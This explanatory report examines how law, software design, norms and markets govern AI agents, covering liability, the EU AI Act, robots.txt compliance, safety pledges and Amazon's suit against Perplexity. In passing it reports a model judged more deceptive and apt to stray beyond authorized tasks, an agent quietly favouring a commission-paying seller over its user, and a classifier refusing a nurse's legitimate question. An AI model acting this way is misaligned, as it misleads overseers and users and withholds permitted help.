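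Liability is especially weak when the user is a government, because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from paying for unlawful acts. A government that wants to break the law now usually needs many people to carry out its orders, and some of them may refuse. It wouldn't face that obstacle if it could use AI agents that obey illegal orders. For such high-stakes uses, O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want deployers to show that an agent follows the law and get approval before putting it to work.

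This proposal conflicts with Desai and Riedl's view less than it appears to. The agent's legal duty would serve mainly as a design requirement, and the people who ignored it would face the penalties. O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect a fine to deter the program itself. The proposal adds breadth, because one requirement could cover situations that no programmer listed. Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but current models can read statutes and court decisions directly.

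The weakness is that obedience to law would then be a trained tendency, and therefore uncertain. An agent committed to obeying the law could also get the facts wrong and mistake a real company for part of an exercise, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should sometimes take actions that may be illegal, and are unsure which laws agents should have to follow. Their case seems strongest for government work, where a human employee's refusal is now an important safeguard and lawsuits are a poor substitute.

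### Logs and human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The law can also require architecture directly. The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to build in automatic logging of events throughout the system's life. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stop it (Article 14). The organization using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The provider and the organization must each generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

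Logging helps with one of the problems Shavell identified, since a victim who can obtain the records has a better chance of showing who caused the harm. The duty to assign trained people does what software can't, because a provider can put a stop button on the screen but can't make its customer employ somebody who knows when to press it.

As of December 2026, none of these duties is in force. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to its *Timeline*, the Council of the EU gave final approval on June 29, 2026 to new dates of December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and border control, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts and toys. The European Commission said this sequence would help ensure that technical standards were ready before companies had to comply.

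That is a reasonable explanation, because "effective" oversight is hard to build without knowing what inspectors will accept. But the delay leaves the duties largely unchanged. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a different criticism, that the Act regulates AI as an artifact, much as older EU laws regulate product safety. This approach assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility is clearly divided among the companies involved. Agents strain all three assumptions because they choose their own steps and use tools that their makers may never have tested.

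Anthropic's shopkeeping experiment shows how much the setting can matter. The shop in Anthropic's offices did much better in its second trial than in its first, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. The same system then ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An inspector who had examined the system only in Anthropic's offices would have overestimated how well it would work elsewhere.

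The Act also classifies systems largely by their intended use. An agent sold for screening job applicants is high-risk, but a shopping agent like Orion normally isn't. A general-purpose agent might do both. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, so its main duties don't apply to many of them.

Responsibility is also hard to assign. One company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it, and each knows things the others don't. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that requiring providers to disclose information will solve this, and they want regulators to monitor agents in use. That would require technical experts, whom governments struggle to hire. The Act also divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which could slow any response to an agent that is causing harm.

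The criticism is convincing about classification and testing before release, but less so about logging, since logs record what an agent does after release. Regulators would need those records to monitor agents in use, which is a reason to extend the logging duty to more agents.

### Product features required by California

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers a narrower group of products. It applies to companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs over time. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is an AI. For users the operator knows are minors, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person and should take a break. Operators must also have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide, and it must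 include referring users at risk to crisis services.

These requirements differ in how much discretion they give the operator. A timer can deliver the three-hour reminder, and anyone can check that it works. Preventing content about self-harm requires judgment about meaning, so the operator will need training, a classifier or both, and some of that content will still get through. The statute lets the operator choose the method, which is sensible given how fast the methods change, but this makes a breach harder to prove than a failure to send the reminder.

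The law also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees, so a lawsuit can be worth bringing even when the user's loss is small.

One weakness is that the special rules for minors depend on what the operator knows, and a company that never asks about age may know very little. Another California law, Assembly Bill 1043, takes an approach close to Lessig's "kids-mode". As enacted in 2025, it requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket to apps, starting in January 2027. A developer whose app receives that signal will find it hard to claim not to know the user's age bracket.

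### When a missing limit is a defect

Courts can also pressure companies to change a product's architecture without a statute that lists required features. In a *design-defect* claim, an injured person argues that a product was dangerous because of how the company designed it, often by pointing to a safer design the company could have used. For an AI product, that safer design may be a runtime limit.

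In the best-known example, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, died by suicide in 2024. She objected to the app's lack of proper age checks and the way its characters imitated real people, among other features. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

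That distinction fits a missing age check, since the check is a separate piece of software that the company could have added. It fits the model less well, because if training made a chatbot more likely to encourage a distressed teenager, the fault lies in both the design and the words. Higher courts might have clarified the distinction, but in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The ruling remains an early decision by one trial judge, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

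The lawsuits may still have had an effect. In late 2025, while Garcia's case and others were pending, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company also faced bad publicity and interest from regulators, so it is impossible to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive establishes that software, including AI systems, is a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

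Most victims would be unable to prove a defect in a model with billions of weights, so the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. A company that breaches the AI Act's logging or oversight duties could therefore be at a serious disadvantage in court, but only once those duties apply.

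The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so Marla couldn't use it to recover the price of an overpriced book. It also exempts free, open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds an exempt model into a product it sells can still be liable, but someone harmed by a private user of that model may have nobody to sue under the directive.

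### What an insurer can check

Insurance could in principle fix the problem of the $2 million firm. A fair premium for $10 million of coverage would be $100,000 without the runtime check and close to zero with it, so an insured firm would save money by spending $60,000 on the check.

But the firm has little reason to buy the insurance. Of the $100,000 premium, $80,000 would cover losses beyond the firm's own assets, which it would never have to pay. Going without both the insurance and the check costs it only $20,000 on average. Shavell shows that a firm in this position will never buy coverage if it cares only about its average outcome, and that even a cautious firm won't if its assets are low enough. A law requiring full coverage would change the firm's decision.

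Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured firm saves $60,000 by skipping the check. Even a firm with $8 million in assets, which would otherwise have bought the check to protect itself, would have no financial reason to buy it. Insurers respond by leaving part of the loss with the customer. Shavell notes that insurers find it easier to verify a safety device than how people behave. By the same logic, an insurer could test whether an agent has a spending cap or keeps logs, but would struggle to find out whether employees read approval requests before clicking "allow". Insurance is therefore likely to encourage runtime limits more than careful supervision.

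Insurers are still deciding what they will cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording for general liability policies that excludes harm from generative AI. Customers whose insurers use it must bear the risk themselves or find separate coverage. Some specialists sell that coverage with conditions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in 2025, links its insurance to audits against a safety standard it developed. Such conditions can spread good practice faster than legislation, but a company can avoid them by going uninsured unless the law or its customers require it to have coverage.

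### What only law can supply

A spending cap can prevent a loss, and a chargeback can return a payment, but neither can pay for years of medical care. Someone has to be legally obliged to provide that money. Shavell argues that ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply than lawsuits do, and that the main reason to have liability is the incentive it gives to reduce risk. Compulsory insurance or a public fund, either of which would need a statute, may therefore compensate victims of AI better than the courts, especially when the company responsible has few assets.

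Law also brings public authority. A court can authorize a search of a fraudster's house or order a company to hand over its logs. Anthropic can close a customer's account and Yangtze can refuse an agent's order, but neither has those powers. A court can also decide who bears a loss when two companies' contracts and software conflict. A legislature can make it illegal to break a technical limit, which gives some protection to limits that are easy to get around.

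Finally, law can impose duties on people who build no safeguards into their systems, while architecture only works if someone chooses to install it. Somebody who runs a retrained open-weight model at home may face almost no built-in limits, but the law still applies. For example, the amendments to the AI Act that delayed the high-risk rules also added a ban on AI practices that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

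People like this are also the hardest for liability to deter, because they may be poor and difficult to find. Shavell lists criminal penalties as one response to injurers who can't pay, since the threat of prison can deter a person with no savings. But the police have to identify the person first, and if the agent is anonymous, they may depend on records kept by somebody else's architecture.

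## How far do norms and voluntary rules govern AI behavior?

The EU's logging and oversight duties won't apply before December 2027, and many uses of AI fall under no specific statute. In the meantime, much depends on norms. A norm is a rule that people maintain by approving of those who follow it and disapproving of those who don't. According to Tien, people comply because they want esteem or want to look like good partners for future dealings. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young 2015) emphasizes that people want to conform when they expect everyone else to. A norm can therefore weaken quickly once people see others breaking it.

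A *usage policy* is a contract term, though it may look like a norm. The developer lists forbidden uses of its model, and customers accept the list when they sign up. If a customer breaches the policy, the developer can close the account or sue, even if nobody else disapproves of what the customer did. Unlike a norm, the policy applies only to those who agreed to it. The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the US military to accept were partly contract terms of this kind.

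### Developers, deployers and users

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and some also publish their system prompts. Outsiders can then hold the company to what it has published. Many developers have also written *safety frameworks*, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Groups of companies make shared commitments too, often at the request of governments.

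Among deployers, norms are often professional standards. Lawyers, for example, expect one another to check every case a brief cites, even if an AI system drafted the brief. Such standards can gain legal force, because a court deciding whether a company was negligent may look at what careful companies in the same business usually do.

Users also have norms, for example about whether to paste a colleague's private message into a chatbot. These norms are the hardest to study because researchers can't see most of the behavior.

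### How robots.txt works

The best-documented norm in this area is older than today's AI. *Crawlers* are programs that visit web pages automatically, for instance to build a search engine's index. In 1994 Martijn Koster defined a way for websites to tell them which pages to avoid, using a text file called robots.txt. A newspaper's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
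Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/press/
```

A crawler that follows the standard first downloads this robots.txt file and looks for its own name. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, finds an entry that bars it from every address on the site, so it should not crawl any of them. A crawler without its own entry follows the group marked with an asterisk. That group allows it to read everything outside the drafts folder, as well as the press folder inside drafts, because the most specific rule applies. If a site has no robots.txt file, crawlers may read everything.

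A robots.txt file can't stop a crawler that ignores it. Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in *RFC 9309*, the formal version of the standard, that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". Compliance depends on the visitor's program, because the website's server will send the page to anyone who asks, including a crawler that gave a false name or never opened the file. They also warn that the file can help intruders by publishing the addresses of folders that the owner wants left alone.

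The norm nevertheless lasted about 30 years, largely because both sides gained from it. Search engines got pages to index, and websites got readers. Druzin (2016), in *Social Norms as a Substitute for Law*, argues that norms can replace some regulation where the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, an idea he takes from the "folk theorem" in game theory. In a simple version, honoring the file is worth *R* a month to a crawler's operator. Ignoring it is worth *T* in the first month, before the website reacts, and *P* in every later month. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be how much the operator values next month compared with this one. Honoring the file then pays if

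*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Suppose *R* is 10 and *T* is 15. If the website can shut the crawler out completely, *P* is 0 and the threshold is one third, so even a fairly impatient operator will comply. If the website can do little to keep the crawler out and *P* is 12, the threshold is above 1, and no operator has a financial reason to comply.

### Do AI crawlers obey it?

The most regular measurements come from TollBit, a company that sells licenses for AI access to websites and so benefits from evidence that voluntary rules don't work. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26 percent of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share. By late 2025, bots ignored the file around 30 percent of the time, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. The figure was 42 percent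 for ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when a user asks ChatGPT a question.

PPC Land (2026) reports TollBit's finding that about 15 percent of identified AI page fetchers reached forbidden pages on European websites in the first half of 2026. The figure covers only one region and one kind of bot, so it doesn't show that compliance improved. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in their robots.txt files.

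These figures may overstate how often operators defy robots.txt, because TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page, even when the operator holds that the file doesn't apply. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity take that position on visits triggered by a user. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its statement that ChatGPT-User would comply. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file. The companies therefore disagree about what the norm covers and also differ in how well they follow it. The argument for an exemption has some merit, since fetching one page for one reader is closer to ordinary browsing than copying a whole site. But the newspaper may still lose a visitor, and no authority rules on how robots.txt applies, so each operator decides for itself.

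The figures may also miss a lot of bot activity. Digiday notes that many scrapers are indistinguishable from human visitors. Bots also break no rule when they visit sites that haven't disallowed them, and only 9 percent of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26 percent in North America.

Researchers without a product to sell have also found uneven compliance. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used controlled files on their own servers and found that compliance varied by category of bot. It also cites a comparison in which reputable news sites restricted AI agents far more often than misinformation sites did. A crawler that follows every restriction could therefore collect a worse selection of news than one that ignores them.

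### From asking to blocking and charging

Websites responded by enforcing their wishes. TollBit counted 336 percent more sites blocking or redirecting AI bots in mid-2025 than a year earlier. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, gave website owners new controls for refusing AI crawlers. It also began testing "pay-per-crawl", which lets publishers set a price that bots must pay before taking content, as ITPro reports. Blocking moves the check from the crawler's software to the website's side, so a crawler that the network recognizes doesn't get the page even if its operator ignores robots.txt.

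A year later Cloudflare made some of this automatic. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced that from September 15, 2026, new domains would by default block training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertisements but still admit search crawlers. *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare is also moving from charging for each crawl to charging when content appears in AI results.

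The norm has survived in a smaller role. A network can refuse to send a page, but it can't control what happens to the text afterwards. Cloudflare therefore added a line about permitted uses to the robots.txt files it manages. For example, a bot may index and quote a page but not reproduce it. The line is still only a request, but a bot that Cloudflare catches abusing it loses its "Verified" status and therefore its access. This threat lowers *P* in the formula above, which makes compliance worthwhile again for operators who expect Cloudflare to catch them.

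Blocking has its own drawbacks. It doesn't stop scrapers that pass as people, and if a crawler collects pages for both search and training, a site can't block one use without blocking the other. Under Cloudflare's September change, customers who block training also block Googlebot unless they opt out. Even asking crawlers to stay away may reduce a site's traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that used robots.txt against AI crawlers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

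### The Paris Call

Norms among developers are harder to observe than visits to a web page. Governments have tried to strengthen these norms through joint declarations. On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI.

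*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had joined the discussions. These absences matter more for a norm than they would for a safety feature. A shutdown mechanism at Anthropic works whether or not Google has one, but a company is less likely to accept a burdensome restraint if it expects its largest competitors not to accept it.

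The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration calls for "tangible and immediate results" but sets no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk. The signers recognize the value of sharing information about incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth. That seems fair, since a developer could decline almost any outside test by arguing that it wasn't appropriate. The promise to publish evaluation results in a standard format may be more useful, because outsiders could then compare companies and notice which had published nothing.

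### Do companies keep their promises?

In Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies, including Google and Meta, made more specific promises. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not done so, including all three Chinese signers, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

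That is a poor result for a promise that requires little more than writing a document. It also doesn't show whether the other twelve would stop developing a profitable model. Each company chooses its own threshold and largely measures its own risk, so outsiders may not be able to tell when a company has crossed its threshold.

The wording of a promise can also make it easy to keep. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, eventually from 15 companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) explains that the first version applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company could therefore keep every commitment without changing how it treated the models it was already selling.

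New pledges keep appearing. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft have signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Google's signature shows that it doesn't object to every shared pledge. But a company that can choose among pledges can pick the least demanding ones.

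### When built-in limits weaken norms

Architecture can take over when a norm fails. But Tien warns that building in limits from the start can damage norms, because norms grow out of experience and public argument, and a built-in limit can cut off both.

Tien gives the example of a phone booth. When the US Supreme Court ruled that a call from a booth deserved legal privacy protection, it pointed out that the caller had closed the door. People understand a closed door as a request for privacy. Tien asks what would have happened if the government had persuaded phone companies to remove the doors. Callers would have had no familiar way to ask for privacy, and the court could not have relied on that custom.

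In another example, drug dealers use a neighborhood's payphones because nobody can trace the calls, so someone has them removed. A ban on such calls would need police and prosecutors, and people could see whom they charged and object. Once the phones are gone, a visitor sees only that there is nowhere to make a call, so people don't recognize the removal as a rule and don't argue about it.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a company's software silently strips customer records from what employees send to a chatbot. The employees may never discuss why this matters, and they will have no habit of leaving the records out when they use a different chatbot at home. Similarly, the owner of a new website on Cloudflare may have a policy on AI agents without ever thinking about them. Tien notes that default settings come to seem normal as people get used to them.

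His argument rests on examples rather than measurements, and his main concern is governments that reshape constitutional rights. The phone booth example also supports a more hopeful conclusion than his, because the door was architecture too and the norm depended on it. Designs that show people a choice, such as an agent that asks Marla before it buys, may strengthen the norms that hidden filters weaken. Blocking of crawlers spread after compliance with robots.txt had already become unreliable, so it is very unlikely to have caused the original failure.

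### What norms do well

*Reconceiving the Internal and Social Enforcement Effects of Expressive Regulation* (Geisinger, 2016) finds regulation that works through norms appealing partly because it costs little to administer and enforce. For example, a website owner can write a robots.txt file in a minute, while detecting disguised scrapers takes specialists and constant updating.

Norms and voluntary rules can also adapt quickly. Koster didn't design robots.txt with AI chatbots in mind, but websites could use it against AI crawlers without waiting for a new law or standard. By the end of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, a large share of the most-used news sites in ten countries were already asking OpenAI's crawler to stay away, according to a study cited in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*.

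Finally, norms cover conduct that no rule mentions. Most office workers would know to ask before deleting another team's files, even without a written rule about shared storage, and they could excuse someone who didn't ask in an emergency. Such norms work best where Druzin's condition holds and the people involved expect to meet again. A large developer deals with the same customers, researchers and governments for years, so it has a reputation to protect. An anonymous scraper, or someone running a retrained model at home, has much less to lose from disapproval.

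## Who controls each lever?

The limits a company can place on an AI model depend mostly on which part of the system the company runs. Similarly, Cloudflare can block AI crawlers because its customers' traffic runs through its network, while a newspaper that relies on a robots.txt file can only ask them to stay away.

### Ten actors and four powers

It matters who can switch off a limit and who can check that it works, as well as who sets it. A deployer may rely on a limit that somebody else can switch off, and a user may choose a setting they can't verify. In the table below, the developer hosts the model and a deployer has built it into a shopping agent like Orion.

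| Actor | Set a limit | Change it | Remove it | See it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model, runs the safety stack, writes the usage policy | Runtime limits within hours, trained limits in the next version | Its own, for one customer or for all | Its own limits and the requests it logs, but not the deployer's internal checks |
| Cloud host | Decides whose software it runs and what that software can connect to | Yes, within its contracts | Its own only | Accounts and computing used; contents only if contract and encryption allow |
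| Deployer | Chooses the system prompt, tools, spending rules and approval steps | Within minutes | Its own, but not the developer's | Its own limits; the developer's mostly by trial |
| Maker of the browser or operating system | Decides what programs on the device may read and control | With an update | With an update | Potentially everything the agent does on the device |
| Counterparty | Refuses requests, or bans agents in its terms | At once, on its own site | Its own only | The requests that arrive, but not always who or what sent them |
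| Payment network | Sets caps and fraud checks | At once | Its own only | Amount, seller and card, but seldom the reason for the purchase |
| Standards body | Decides what a protocol can express | In a new version, which companies may ignore | In a new version | The text of the standard, but not how companies apply it |
| Legislature | Passes a statute | By amendment, often over years | By repeal; it can also outlaw a company's limit | What companies must disclose |
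| Court | Orders a party to act or stop | When a party asks | Its own orders, and other limits it finds unlawful | The evidence before it |
| User | Chooses settings, gives instructions, refuses approval | At any time | Their own only | The settings, but rarely whether they work |

The cloud host, whose data centers the model runs in, can stop everything a customer does there by closing their account, but it usually can't make the model refuse some requests and answer others.

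Browser and operating system makers have a surprising amount of power over agents. Some agents use a screen as a person would, and Desai and Riedl point out that most operating systems already have APIs for controlling the mouse pointer and keyboard. Apple or Microsoft could restrict those APIs to limit every such agent on its operating system, including competitors' agents, without changing any model. A standards body's power is less direct. If a payment protocol has no field for the customer's budget, a shop that relies on the protocol can't check that budget.

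The deployer's instructions usually outrank the user's. Under OpenAI's February 2025 specification, its models should follow OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the company that built the product, and then the user's. Desai and Riedl, who discuss the specification, warn that an agent built this way may not be loyal to its user. Suppose Marla asks for a phonograph under $450. One shop sells a model for $300, but the agent buys the same model for $350 from another shop because that shop pays the agent's company a commission. The agent has respected her limit, but she paid $50 more because of an instruction she can't see.

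Even a user's own settings may be hard to verify, because a user can't tell whether a switch works by looking at it. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a switch that is supposed to control access to the user's browsing history. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports that a lawsuit disputes whether the switch works.

Legislatures can regulate companies outside their borders. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and systems whose output people use in the EU. A court's reach is narrower because somebody has to bring a case, but it can act against a single company without waiting for a new statute.

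The developer can also decline to release a model, which is the coarsest lever of all. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed the *Wall Street Journal*'s account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Withholding a model removes the risk that runtime checks will fail during customer use, but it also denies the model to people who would have used it harmlessly, and it does not by itself limit how the developer uses the model internally. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

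### The same model in three places

Releasing a model also means deciding where it will run. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarize patients' records and answer questions from staff.

If the developer hosts the model, the records go to the developer's servers. When somebody discovers a new jailbreak, the developer can update its classifier the same day, and the hospital gets the fix without doing anything. But if the classifier blocks a nurse's question about a fatal dose of a painkiller, the hospital has to ask the developer for an exception.

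The hospital could instead use the model through its own account with a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The cloud company runs a copy of the model, and the hospital can use it but normally can't download the weights. The developer often can't see the records or the questions, which is good for patients' privacy but makes it harder for the developer to notice misuse. Who runs the classifiers depends on the contracts. The developer may require them as a condition of supplying the model, or leave filtering to the cloud company and the hospital. A fix may take longer, because the cloud company has to install it and the hospital may want to test it first.

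If the developer publishes the weights, the hospital can run the model on its own machines. Nobody outside the hospital can then read the records or switch the model off, and the hospital can retrain the model to answer the nurse. The hospital also has to supply every runtime check itself and, after a jailbreak, install any corrected version the developer publishes.

| Power | Hosted by the developer | In the customer's cloud account | Open weights |
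|---|---|---|---|
| Set runtime limits | Developer and deployer | Deployer and cloud host; developer only through its contracts | Whoever runs the copy |
| Change trained limits | Developer, for everyone at once | Developer, by supplying a new version | Whoever runs the copy, by retraining it |
| Remove runtime limits | Developer and deployer, each its own | Deployer or cloud host, as far as the contracts allow | Whoever runs the copy |
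| See the requests | Developer and deployer | Deployer; cloud host and developer only as far as the contracts allow | Whoever runs the copy |
| Cut off access | Developer | Cloud host; developer only through the host | Nobody, once a copy is on private hardware |

The developer loses every power in the table as we move from left to right. The cloud host gains some powers in the middle arrangement and loses them in the last, unless the customer rents the hardware. The deployer gains powers at each step, but it also takes on work that a small organization may do badly. A hospital with a good security team might reasonably prefer the middle arrangement. A dental practice would probably be safer with a hosted model, because nobody there will be watching for new jailbreaks.

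Counterparties and payment networks keep their powers in all three arrangements. Yangtze can refuse an order, and a bank can decline a payment, wherever the agent's model runs. Legislatures and courts also keep their formal powers, but with open weights they may have to find thousands of operators instead of one developer.

### Tethered appliances

In *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain described this difference using personal computers and "tethered appliances". Owners can install any program they like on a personal computer, whereas the maker of a tethered appliance can still alter it after selling it. His examples of tethered appliances include video recorders, game consoles and mobile phones. The maker can repair them remotely, but can also remove a function the buyer paid for.

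Tethered products are easy to regulate because a government or court has to reach only the maker. In one of Zittrain's cases, a jury found in 2006 that video recorders from the satellite company EchoStar infringed a patent held by its competitor TiVo. The judge ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in most of the machines, even though they were already in customers' homes. A higher court put the order on hold. Nobody would have proposed such an order for ordinary video recorders, because the company would have had to visit every house.

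In another case, the FBI had a company use a car's built-in emergency communication system to listen to the people inside. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled against this, largely because the eavesdropping kept the emergency service from working. That is weak protection, since it would disappear if engineers built a system that could eavesdrop without disrupting the service.

A hosted model is tethered to its developer even more tightly than a video recorder is to its manufacturer, because the customer never has a copy. The developer can change the model's behavior for every user between one request and the next. A statute that applies to a handful of developers therefore affects millions of people, just as Lessig's proposal for a "kids-mode" depended on two browser makers. The best argument for keeping powerful models hosted is that if a legislature decides that models must not help with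 nerve agents, the developers can carry out that decision.

But because a host can comply, others also make demands of it. In May 2025 a judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. The obligation lasted until September, and most of the people affected had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A developer that had only published its weights would have had no such logs to preserve. Governments, copyright owners and large customers can press a host to add a limit, drop one or hand over records, and the host can't credibly say that it is unable to comply. Users then depend on the host being willing to refuse and on the law protecting it when it does.

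### Amazon and Perplexity

When two companies each control part of the architecture and disagree, one may ask a court to enforce its limits. Amazon did this in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity over the AI assistant in Comet.

A customer can tell the assistant to find something on Amazon and buy it. The appeals court, quoted in the AI and copyright law blog *ChatGPT Is Eating the World* (2026), said that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. A brief supporting Perplexity, quoted in MediaPost's *Watchdogs To Court*, stressed that only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon's servers.

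Perplexity could have programmed its Comet assistant to stop at any Amazon page. Amazon asked Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, but Perplexity refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Amazon tried to keep Comet out itself and failed, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Amazon also complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an agent.

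Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and on a similar California law. Perplexity answered that only its users had accessed Amazon. On March 9, 2026, a federal trial judge provisionally sided with Amazon, holding that customers' permission did not replace Amazon's, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Her injunction barred Perplexity from using agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. She gave Perplexity seven days to seek a pause, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, granted one before the injunction took effect.

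On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw the injunction out. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sets out the reasoning:

1. The federal law punishes a person or company that accesses a computer without authorization.
2. The assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
3. The customer who uses the tool accesses Amazon, through the customer's own computer.
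4. Perplexity therefore probably did not break the law, and the California claim fails for the same reason.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for using agents. They limited the ruling to "access" under these laws and to the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

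The third step is the most debatable, because Perplexity's servers determine the clicks when a customer asks for toothpaste. The court's answer depended on the path the data took, since Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Wilson Sonsini accordingly advises companies that make agents to avoid direct server connections. A company could follow that advice without changing what its agent buys or how much the customer supervises it. But Amazon's reading would have let any website make the use of a browser feature a possible crime by objecting to it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute warned the court, in a brief also described by MediaPost, that journalists and researchers use similar tools. Because the law carries criminal penalties, reading it too narrowly seems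 safer than reading it too broadly.

On September 10 the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter a lot if it concerns how the assistant reaches Amazon, because the August ruling depended on those facts.

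### Does an agent need the seller's cooperation?

Desai and Riedl argue that people who fear shopping agents overlook the seller. They write that an agent told to buy two pints of blueberries for no more than $4 a pint can't do so unless the store cooperates. They add that sellers and banks can refuse an agent that causes too many returns or chargebacks, so its maker has a strong incentive to behave responsibly.

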